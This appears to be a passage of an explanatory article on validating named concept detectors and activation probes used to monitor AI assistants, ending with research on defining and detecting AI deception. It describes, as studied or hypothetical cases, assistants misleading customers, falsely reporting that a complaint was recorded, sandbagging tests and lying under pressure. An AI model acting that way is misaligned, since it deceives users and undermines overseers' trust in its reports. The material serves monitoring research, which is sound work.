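The company measures its detector against people's labels, which contain mistakes. Suppose two annotators each mislabel a share e of messages, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree on 15% of messages, e is about 8%. A perfect detector would therefore score only about 92% against either annotator. A detector that scored 90% against one annotator would be right about 98% of the time, provided its errors are unrelated to the annotator's. Against the majority label of three such annotators, a perfect detector would score 98%.

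Annotation errors distort measured performance more when the label is rare. In a test with 100 threats and 900 innocent messages, an annotator with this error rate would label about 165 messages as threats, but only 92 of them would be threats. The perfect detector would then seem to catch just 56% of threats.

The calculation assumes that annotators are equally accurate, that they err as often on innocent messages as on threats, and that their errors are independent. Real annotators probably make most of their mistakes on the same difficult messages. If both are wrong on 5% of messages and they still disagree on 15%, each is wrong about 13% of the time, and a perfect detector scores 87%. A detector that learned their shared mistakes could score higher than a perfect one.

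The calculation also assumes that each message either is or isn't a threat, and that annotators can be wrong about which. This fails when people differ in their values. Suppose the entire 15% disagreement arises because one annotator counts lawful pressure as a threat and the other doesn't. Neither has made a mistake. A detector that follows the first annotator's rule will score 100% against that person and 85% against the other, and no detector can average more than 92.5% against the two. This is almost the same ceiling as before, but adding annotators won't bring the company closer to a true answer. The company has to choose a rule and measure the detector against labels that follow it.

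### What to do with borderline cases

Majority labels are the simplest option, but they can conflict with the cost rule. If 30% of people consider the tax-office message a threat, the majority label will usually be "innocent", and a detector trained on these labels will learn to score the message near 0. The reviewer would then not see it, although the threshold of 0.05 was meant to catch it.

Soft labels avoid this by keeping the share of annotators who said yes. The training target for the tax-office message would be 0.3 instead of 0. The usual training penalty for a detector that gives a score of q to a message with share s is

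−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

which is lowest when q equals s. The detector therefore learns to predict how many people would call a message a threat, and the company can apply a different threshold to that share for each action. The drawback is the number of annotators. With three per message, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

A single share also hides what kind of disagreement there is. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for graded ratings:

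index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

If everyone rates a comment as "maybe offensive", the index is 0. If half say "no" and half say "yes", it is 1, although the average rating is the same. One of their examples is a comment criticizing men who call their girlfriends insulting names. Its index is 0.8 because three annotators found it inoffensive and two found it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the insults.

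Zhang and Çöltekin also tested whether software can predict annotators' disagreement from the text alone. They used about 36,000 posts rated for offensiveness by roughly 4 annotators each, 6,000 rated for hate speech by roughly 11, and 106,000 rated for toxicity by roughly 5. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about 0.3 to 0.45. It was highest for hate speech, perhaps because the other two datasets had too few annotators per post to measure disagreement reliably. Models trained on the full range of ratings predicted disagreement only slightly better than models trained on ratings reduced to yes or no, with correlations of up to 0.39 against 0.34 for offensiveness and 0.45 against 0.44 for hate speech.

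For toxicity, Zhang and Çöltekin's models scored 0.92 on F1, which combines the share of disputed posts found with the share of flagged posts that are disputed. A program that always answered "disputed" would score the same, because people disagreed on about 85% of the posts. The models did worst on the most polarized posts, predicting an index of about 0.4 when the true value was close to 1. Such posts were rare, and the split may depend more on the annotators' politics or experience than on the text. The models used a small text encoder, and a larger model might do better. For now, a company could use such predictions to decide which messages need more annotators, but it can't rely on them to find conflicts of values.

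Another option is to have a person review borderline cases, while messages with low scores pass and those with very high scores trigger an automatic response. OpenAI does something similar with potential violence. Reviewers can dismiss a flagged conversation or escalate it to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The debt collector could use 0.05 as its lower threshold, but it would have to recalculate the upper one, because the alternative to shutting down the assistant would now be human review instead of no alarm. This option suits concepts with few borderline cases. The debt collector's assistant sends 2,000 stern reminders in every 100,000 conversations, so reviewers would spend most of their time on those.

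When the number of reviewers is fixed, the company can rank messages and have people read from the top. If reviewers can read 200 of 10,000 conversations a day, the threshold is wherever the top 2% begins. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes a related approach that adapts the threshold to the available resources. Ranking doesn't need calibrated scores, and people often agree on an order even when they disagree about the boundary, as the DisaBench annotators did with categories of harm. But Gao's results show that a detector can rank well overall and poorly at the very top, which is the only part the reviewers see. The number of alarms also stays the same when the number of threats changes, so reviewers read harmless messages when there are few threats and miss threats when there are many. And since the top message may be harmless, a company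 still needs a threshold for suspending accounts or calling the police.

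## Checking that the detector responds to what the word names

A carefully chosen threshold doesn't help if the detector measures something other than what it is named for. When a team calls a detector "threat", the name is a hypothesis about what makes the detector fire. The evidence for it is usually a set of examples, and other properties may fit those examples just as well. Kim's probe for "CEO" had probably learned to detect suits and ties, and some probes meant to detect true statements turned out to track something other than truth. The debt collector's "threat" detector may have learned to detect deadlines, capital letters or the word "report".

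The risk is greater for sparse autoencoder features, because they get their names only after training, on the strength of a few texts.

### Wider, narrower or merely overlapping

Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the detector's firings that are real cases. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are threats, and the company tests three detectors that are all called "threat". The counts are invented.

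| What the detector has learned | Fires on | Threats among these | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unpleasant consequence (wider) | 270 | 97 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Threats of violence (narrower) | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| An angry tone (overlapping) | 100 | 56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The detectors have similar F1 scores but make different kinds of errors. At the earlier costs of $5 per false alarm and $95 per miss, errors cost $1,150 for the "unpleasant consequence" detector, $6,650 for "violence" and $4,400 for "angry tone". The "angry tone" detector has the best F1, but its errors cost almost four times as much as those of the "unpleasant consequence" detector. A company should therefore look at precision and recall separately.

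Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured this kind of mismatch for a concept that people don't argue about, a token's first letter. They took 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each of the 936 pairings of an autoencoder with a letter, they looked for the smallest feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter.

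The feature covered roughly the same tokens as the letter in only 5% of the pairings, and it was wider in 55%. These wider features typically caught 97% of the letter's tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so their precision was only about 0.36. The first row of the table above uses the same proportions. Picking the feature with the best F1 instead of the smallest feature also gave a match in only 5% of pairings.

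The extra tokens for the "b" feature included getBean and listBox, and features generally fired much more often on tokens with the letter in second place than on tokens without it in either of the first two places. The autoencoders seem to have learned a sensible concept, something like "this letter near the start", but it differs from the one in the name.

In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with s, and on 306 of these a feature for the letters "st" fired instead. Only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" feature start with s. Others, such as isStatic and RestController, have "st" further along. Someone who watched only the "s" feature would miss "stasis" and have no sign that another feature had fired. A "threat" feature could fail to fire on the tax-office message in the same way, because a feature for tax authorities fires instead.

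The usual test can hide such mismatches. When a language model wrote a rule for the "b" feature, the rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 was only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group, so a rule that is too broad can still score well because there are few other tokens for it to include by mistake. In a random sample of features, the language model wrote a rule for 79%, but only 26% had a rule that passed even this easier held-out test.

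Spelling is an odd test for a language model, which receives tokens rather than letters, and Gemma 2 2B is small. Features for threats in a large model might match their names better. But "bean" clearly starts with b, so the mismatch here can't come from vague human concepts. With "threat", the company will also have to deal with a vague concept.

### Testing features against human labels

Combining features can improve the match. Zhang and colleagues required several features to fire at once, which removes false alarms but also loses some real cases. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, three features together raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.59. For pictures of the tench, a fish, five features raised it from 0.45 to 0.77.

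*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) combined features the other way, counting a concept as present if any feature in a group fired. This suits a concept that the autoencoder has split across several features. For example, it might have separate features for violent and legal threats. The study used image models and pictures that people had already labelled with attributes. Groups of features consistently matched these labels better than single features did.

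A feature can match the labels for an attribute while detecting something else that correlates with it. If birds with striped bellies usually have a certain beak, for example, a feature that detects the beak would seem to detect stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. A feature that detects stripes should be active for the striped bird and inactive for the plain one.

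Larger autoencoders did better on the labels but tended to do worse on the image pairs. With more features to choose from, one is more likely to fit the labels by luck. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. They recommend a moderate size.

Researchers also check whether their tests are reliable. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with 16,384 known features, so the precision and recall of each learned feature can be calculated against the truth. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds a negative control by scoring autoencoders on features they don't track. A high score on those features means the metric is faulty. The debt collector could run the same check with a detector it knows to be useless, such as one that flags every message with an odd number of words. If that detector scores well, the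 company should fix its test before trusting any other result.

### One name for many features

Even when a feature's name is accurate, a reviewer may not be able to tell from it which feature fired. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features that experts had named by hand in two small language models. The experts had used only 235 different names, and 593 features shared their name with at least one other. They had given the name "plural nouns" to 101 features in 18 different places in the models.

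McCann calculated how much a reviewer who reads only the name still doesn't know. If n features share a name, the reviewer needs another log₂ n bits of information to pick out the right one, where each bit halves the list of candidates. Averaged over all the features, the missing information is

Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the 235 names. A unique name leaves 0 bits missing, and "plural nouns" leaves 6.66. The average is 2.85 bits, out of the 9.50 it takes to pick one feature from 722. Since 2 to the power of 2.85 is about 7.2, the reviewer is on average as unsure as someone choosing between seven equally likely candidates.

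Seven is a kind of average that gives little weight to the worst cases. For 129 features the name leaves one candidate, and for 101 features it leaves 101 candidates. The ordinary average is more than 20 candidates per feature.

Features with the same name can respond to different things. The experts' notes show that some "plural nouns" features fired in algebra and others in scientific text, and the experts weren't sure that one of these features was real. One "threat" feature might likewise respond to threats in fiction and another to threats in legal letters, and the debt collector would want an alarm only for the legal ones. Repeated names matter less if the features all respond to the same thing, because a reviewer may not care which of seven "threat" features fired. Most of the common names in this collection concern grammar, so many of the features come from one narrow area, and names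 might repeat less often in a random sample.

The usual way of scoring names doesn't reveal the problem. A language model receives the name and a text and predicts whether the feature fires, and "plural nouns" could predict all 101 features fairly well. McCann proposes a discrimination test instead:

1. For each feature, find the eight others that fire on the most similar texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect texts on which only the feature fires and texts on which only the neighbour fires.
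3. Have a language model judge how well the name fits each text.
4. Calculate how often the feature's own texts get the higher score. If the name fits both features equally well, the result will be about 0.5.

With four pairs of texts per neighbour, the test takes about 32 times as much work as the usual score. McCann did not run it, so we don't know how well existing names would do. For a company with a few dozen concepts, the extra work would be small. Reviewers should also see any notes that come with a name. Of the 70 notes in the collection, 39 contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". The names average three words and leave these qualifications out, which is one reason some researchers prefer free-text descriptions.

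### Concept names in an interpretable model

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has named concepts built in. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained it to pass its predictions through a layer of these concepts, plus an unnamed part for whatever they don't cover. The concepts had to be named before training, and a language model wrote most of the names.

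That model tagged 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, and Madsen and colleagues dropped about 17,000 of these clusters because their tags didn't belong together. The language model then gave each remaining cluster a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. The merging and the descriptions should both reduce the problem that McCann found.

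A language model rated how relevant each concept was to the passage it came from, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average over 12.2 million pairs of concepts and passages was 3.50, and 98% of pairs scored at least 2. Human annotators rated a sample of only 50 passages. Madsen and colleagues then trained a classifier to assign the concepts to new text, and its choices had a lower average rating of 2.94. Because this classifier labelled the text on which Steerling-8B learned its concepts, 2.94 is the better measure of how relevant the model's training labels were.

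These ratings test whether an assigned concept fits the passage, which is close to precision. They can't show how often the classifier missed a concept that belonged. They also don't test whether a reader could tell a concept from its nearest neighbours, or whether two readers would understand its name the same way. A company that wanted to use such a concept in an alert would have to check all of this with its own annotators for the few concepts it needs.

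### Building a cleaner test

A company that starts from its own concept can write better examples than it would find. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, call this delineating the concept, and they used a five-step procedure to do it for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

1. Define the concept by listing its features.
2. Collect templates that have nothing to do with the concept. They took 30,000 short passages from old books.
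3. For each template, have a language model write two passages that copy its sentence structure, one with the concept and one without. They changed the setting every five examples, from sport to politics and so on.
4. Have a separately prompted model label all the passages again, after checking that it agrees with people on more than 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples.
5. Keep only the pairs whose two passages got opposite labels.

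This gave 8,296 to 15,350 examples per concept, which can train a probe for any model. Probes for ambition were about 90% accurate.

Give-away words are hard to keep out of such pairs. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The sentences have similar structures, but only Jake's contains "aim" and "reach", so a probe could learn to detect those words instead of ambition.

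A probe was right 87% of the time when it received only the average of the model's token representations from before the first layer, which carry no context. Averaging also discards word order, so the probe was relying on the words alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that averaging is enough to detect a concept in a short text. Another explanation is that the pairs contained give-away words, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that subtle cues may remain.

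They also trained probes on shuffled labels or random text, and accuracy fell to about 50%. This suggests the probes rely on information in the activations rather than just memorizing examples. The probes could still be relying on give-away words, because shuffling also breaks the link between those words and the labels.

Their test on longer texts is more convincing. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, and only two sentences in each story expressed the concept. On average, the output of a probe applied to the latest word's activations rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards. A probe applied to a running average of the activations for all the words so far did not show this pattern.

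The debt collector can check for give-away words by training a classifier that only counts words. If it does almost as well as the probe, the examples are too easy. The company should then add near misses, which resemble threats but aren't, and some threats in unusual wording. The messages below are invented and follow the company's revised definition, which counts a message as a threat only if the assistant says the company will do something unwelcome unless the customer pays.

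| Message from the assistant | Threat? | What the detector may have learned if it gets this wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Please pay by Friday. We never report customers to the tax office." | No | The words "report" and "tax office" |
| "You say your landlord will evict you unless you pay him." | No | Any threat, whoever makes it |
| "GREAT NEWS! Your payment arrived TODAY!" | No | Capital letters and exclamation marks |
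| "If you file your return late, the tax office may charge interest." | No | Any unpleasant consequence |
| "Friday is the last day to pay. Unpaid files go to the tax office on Saturday." | Yes | Only the wording "or we will" |

The company needs several messages of each kind, because a detector can get a single one right by luck. It should also put both halves of a pair in the same set, training or test. Otherwise the detector may do well on the test by recognizing a template it saw in training.

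### When the speaker matters

A detector can pass all of these tests and still fail on words whose force depends on who says them. For example, some members of the groups targeted by slurs have reclaimed them and use them among themselves with pride or affection. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) studied three reclaimed slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. For each slur, six to nine members of the targeted group labelled 100 online posts.

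The annotators didn't agree much. Alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory, but even there alpha didn't exceed 0.33. Chance and colleagues didn't train the annotators, to avoid biasing them, and a detailed rule might have produced more agreement.

The annotators also said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues compared the answers with scores from Google's Perspective API, which rates only the text and so gives the same score in both cases. The table shows the average gap between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

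| Slur | Gap if the author belongs to the group | Gap if the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective in effect treats everyone who writes the n-word as an outsider to the group it targets, giving every post with the word a score of at least 0.40. It also rated a post about smoking 20 cigarettes as a likely attack, because the British slang for a cigarette is also an anti-gay slur. The exact gaps are uncertain, because there were few annotators, all from AI research networks, and the posts included only those that another classifier had rated either very toxic or not toxic.

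More training on the text alone can't solve this, because the right answer for the same text depends on who wrote it. The company could have the detector report only that the word is present and leave the judgment to someone who can see who wrote it. A company that monitors its own assistant is better off than a social network because it always knows who the speaker is, but it still has to allow for quotations and role-play.

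### When the setting matters

Context can also change what follows from a word. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but airplanes with broken engines are not. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether language models make such adjustments. For 199 pairs of a category and a feature, it measured how likely a model was to continue a phrase like "Airplanes are" with "fast", relative to the model's most likely next word. If a model uses the category flexibly, "fast" should be most likely for "airplanes with strong engines", then about equally likely for "airplanes" and "red airplanes", less likely for "airplanes with broken engines", and least likely for "slow airplanes".

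The twelve models tested had between 14 million and 32 billion parameters. Larger models were better at ignoring irrelevant details such as colour, and the share of pairs in the right order rose from 71% to as much as 96%. But they were worse at responding to a context that should strengthen the link, where the share fell from 82% to about 50%, which is chance. Models of every size were near chance at ranking red airplanes above those with broken engines. They put broken engines above "slow airplanes" in only 10% to 24% of cases. This last result may be partly an artefact, because "slow" and "fast" often appear together and one word may make the other more likely.

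Mun and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on children's stories with invented categories added, such as "pezzdens", which are fast. A model trained only on many repetitions of the bare statement still followed it when irrelevant details changed (90% in the right order), but contexts that should have strengthened it almost never did (3%). A mixture of plain statements, examples, exceptions and explained exceptions scored best overall, but only by 51% to 47%.

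The study measured word predictions in models that had no training as assistants, so it doesn't show that a threat detector would fail in the same way. It is still a reason to vary the setting in a detector's training examples, and the debt collector can borrow the ordering as a test. It would score five versions of the tax-office message, and the scores should fall in this order, with the original and the irrelevant change about equal:

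- **Strengthened:** "Pay by Friday or we will report you to the tax office and tell your employer."
- **Original:** "Pay by Friday or we will report you to the tax office."
- **Irrelevant change:** "Pay by Tuesday or we will report you to the tax office."
- **Weakened:** "Pay by Friday or we may have to report the debt to the tax office, but call us if you need more time."
- **Contradicted:** "We will not report you to the tax office, even if you can't pay by Friday."

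### After the model changes

A detector that passes every test may stop working when the company updates the underlying model, because the update can change the model's activations while the probe's weights stay the same. GAVEL's detector worked on new languages, but the model had not changed.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and others were fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples. After quantization, a probe's AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, it fell by at least that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven ended up below 0.70. The study's 2,520 cases are far from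 independent, because many differed only in the layer or the training sample.

The four concepts Duan tested held up very differently. The table below covers all the updates, and its last three columns compare each probe before and after an update.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Median fall in AUROC | Median fall in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
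|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 0.089 | 7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 36% | 0.024 | 10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21% | 0.014 | 12 points |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.99 | 8% | 0.005 | 3 points |

AUROC again doesn't show how a probe performs at a realistic threshold. The high-stakes probe's AUROC barely fell, but the share of cases it caught dropped by 12 percentage points. The last probe's name may also be misleading. The "refusal-compliance" examples contrast unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound unsafe, so the probe may detect danger in the request rather than anything about refusing.

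The detector for "contains personal information", the most descriptive of the four labels, failed most often, which weakens the case for descriptive labels. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces narrow features close to the surface of the text more easily than broad ones such as harmfulness. However, this probe was also the weakest before fine-tuning, and two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning changed how the model handles personal information. Four concepts are too few to separate these explanations. Whichever is right, people's agreement on a label doesn't guarantee that its detector will keep working after fine-tuning.

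The information usually remained in the model after the update. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the updated model typically regained 98% of what they had lost. Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. The company runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its loss or got back above 0.70. That is a lenient standard, but the probe for personal information returned to its original level.

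Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, made the probe less dependent on one model. They chose several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and described each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. If a message's activations are at 20 degrees to the first anchor's and 75 degrees to the second's, its first two coordinates are 20 and 75. Two models can process the same anchors even if their activation vectors have different lengths, so a probe trained on one model can run on the other.

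These probes held up better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning, and many of them worked on a different model. Probes for unsafe replies had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.88 on two datasets with the original model, and averaged 0.86 and 0.84 when transferred to other models. But some transfers failed completely. A probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.52 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is close to guessing. A probe trained on that model scored about 0.79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe failed to detect. A company that moves a detector to a new model therefore still needs some labelled messages from that model to check whether the detector works.

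### Checks for a named detector

| Check | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| Measure precision and recall separately, on ordinary traffic as well as on a balanced test set | The detector is wider or narrower than its name |
| Score a detector that is known to be useless | The test itself is faulty |
| See whether the name separates the feature from its nearest neighbours | Several features fit the same name |
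| Train a word-counting classifier on the same examples | Give-away words reveal the answer |
| Change only the concept in a message, and add near misses | The detector follows something that usually accompanies the concept |
| Ask annotators to suppose a different speaker | The text alone can't settle the label |
| Strengthen, weaken and contradict the same message | The detector ignores the setting |
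| Run the same labelled messages again after every model update | The probe no longer fits the model |

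## Words for mental states: the case of deception

All of these checks assume that someone can label the test messages. An annotator can usually decide whether a message is a threat by comparing it with the definition. To decide whether it is deceptive, the annotator would also have to know what the speaker believed and wanted, which the message doesn't show. Companies still want a deception detector, because an assistant that deceives people could also hide its other faults from them.

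### Three definitions and four examples

No definition of lying is universally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. A dictionary definition requires a false statement and an intention to deceive. Under the most widely accepted definition, the statement doesn't have to be false, but the speaker must disbelieve it and intend someone else to believe it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the standard philosophical view of deceiving, which is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. This doesn't require a lie, because a true statement can also cause a false belief.

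A monitoring team could therefore build its label on falsehood, on disbelief or on intent. The table applies each to the same four cases.

| What the assistant does | False statement? | Against its own belief? | Intent to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a customer the wrong balance because the account record is out of date | Yes | No | No |
| Says truthfully "We reported forty customers last month" to make this customer fear a report, knowing that the company reports only businesses | No | No | Yes |
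| Plays a crooked debt collector in an exercise the user asked for, and says "I have already called your employer" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says "I am Qwen" because its instructions begin "You are Qwen", although it is Google's Gemini | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

A label for false statements would flag the outdated record and the exercise but miss the remark about forty customers, the only clear attempt to mislead.

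Published definitions of AI deception differ in the same way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intent, only that the system's behavior induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit its objectives. The wrong balance might count under that definition if it was too high and the customer paid it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception as misleading someone with untrue information, which leaves out the forty customers, while the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explicitly includes true statements and omissions. Two teams using different definitions could report very different rates of deception for the same model without either making a mistake.

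Ordinary speakers treat lying as a matter of degree. The linguists Coleman and Kay had people judge stories that combined three elements in different ways: whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The speaker's disbelief counted most towards calling the statement a lie, followed by intent and then actual falsity, according to the English-language history blog hellog (2016). A monitor therefore can't check the element that matters most to people by comparing the statement with the facts.

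Detailed guidelines can settle some cases, including the outdated record and the exercise. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes honest mistakes, openly presented fiction and any deceptive plan that the model considers but then drops. Under its guidelines, a contradiction alone doesn't count as deception, and a disclaimer doesn't excuse misleading content. But withholding information counts only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a false impression, so annotators still have to judge intent.

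### Why the labels are hard to assign

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. They are interested in strategic deception, where a system makes systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. By their definition, a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by assuming that it does.

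Some misleading behavior is only a habit. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it let out to play, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will think. If someone trains a model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, the model is probably more like the dog. Overseers can test this by changing what the other party knows. If a dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it has probably just learned a habit. The debt collector could run the same test by checking whether its assistant still makes a false claim to a customer who says they have already looked it up.

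Role-play causes a different problem. The honesty benchmark MASK puts a model under pressure to lie and separately elicits its beliefs. In one scenario, the model guards a secret facility under the White House, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it wrote the scene like a short story, describing its own posture and facial expression between lines of dialogue. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety or machine learning researchers, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real applications. However, the question itself may have led the model to suspect a test.

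Instructions can also change what a model believes. After reading "You are Qwen", Gemini kept that identity under most questioning. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and in the MASK scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it return to its real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that "I am Qwen" may be an honest answer. Similarly, if the debt-collection assistant's instructions falsely state that the company reports all late payers, and the assistant repeats this, the company has deceived the customer but the assistant may not have. In that case, even a detector that works perfectly on the assistant's activations might find no deception.

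We usually infer what people and animals believe from what they want and do. A dog that creeps towards an unattended plate wants food and probably believes that nobody is watching. With a language model, we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs, and in a chat its only actions are more words. Assistants that use tools leave better evidence, because we can compare what they say with what they do. For example, an assistant may tell a customer that it has recorded a complaint when the log shows that it never tried to.

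Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient.

| Workaround | Advantage | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes and whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to mislead is clear evidence | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
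| Train a model to hold a chosen belief and lie about it | Researchers know which belief they tried to instil | Training may change only what the model says, and if it hides the belief well, nobody can confirm that it has it |
| Study deception that occurs naturally | Models take actions that reveal more | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
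| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalizes | This often works in machine learning | Nobody can check without clear cases of strategic deception |

They also suggest that a detector of known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, but it would miss the remark about forty customers because the remark is true. It would catch that deception only if the assistant later stated a falsehood, for example when answering a follow-up question.

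Liars' Bench takes the first route. It collects lies and honest replies from open-weight models, and counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. Existing detectors fail on some types of lie in the dataset, especially those the transcript alone doesn't reveal, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used the Liars' Bench data to ask how much of a model an outside auditor needs to see. Access to the layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to more layers didn't always help with types of lie missing from the training data.

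Human reviewers can't be expected to detect deception by intuition. People detect other people's lies barely better than chance, and text classifiers built to detect lies average 74.4% accuracy, according to research reviewed in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026).

### One probe or many

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing method to ask whether a single probe can detect every kind of deception.

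1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale.
2. Present it to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive.
3. Record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't see whether the statement turns out to be true.
4. Train the probe to tell which instruction came first.

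They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. A team trying to improve its probe would therefore probably gain more from changing the wording of the instructions than from collecting more facts.

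Next, they wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, five of them from MASK. The baseline probe's instructions told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person.

| Dataset | Baseline AUROC | Best of the 16 specific probes |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
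| MASK: disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK: repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK: lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, picked using a small validation set, averaged 0.721. So most of the improvement came from using a different probe for each dataset.

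However, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset by testing every probe on that dataset. A company can't do this for deception it has not yet seen. Choosing the highest score afterwards can also inflate the result by chance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. If 16 probes scored these at random, the best would average an AUROC of about 0.64. On the roughly 200 replies about known facts, the best would average about 0.57, so the 0.697 there is not just luck. But the baseline's 0.374 is so far below chance that reversing its scores would give 0.626. Reversal alone could therefore have produced much of the improvement on this dataset, though someone would have had to know to reverse the scores.

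Natarajan and colleagues ran two further tests to address the problem of hindsight. In the first, they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset. The same probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice is fairly stable, but it still requires labelled examples of the deception in question. In the second, they generated new test data for each of the 16 types by telling the model to behave that way, using different words from the training instructions. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of the 16 types and was among the top three on 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

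The paper concludes that a company can reach the higher figure if it knows the type of deception in advance. The synthetic test supports this only in part. The model was again following an instruction to deceive, which is similar to the examples the probes were trained on, and nobody had to work out which type of deception a realistic case involved. Several of the synthetic sets were also easy enough that many different probes did well on them.

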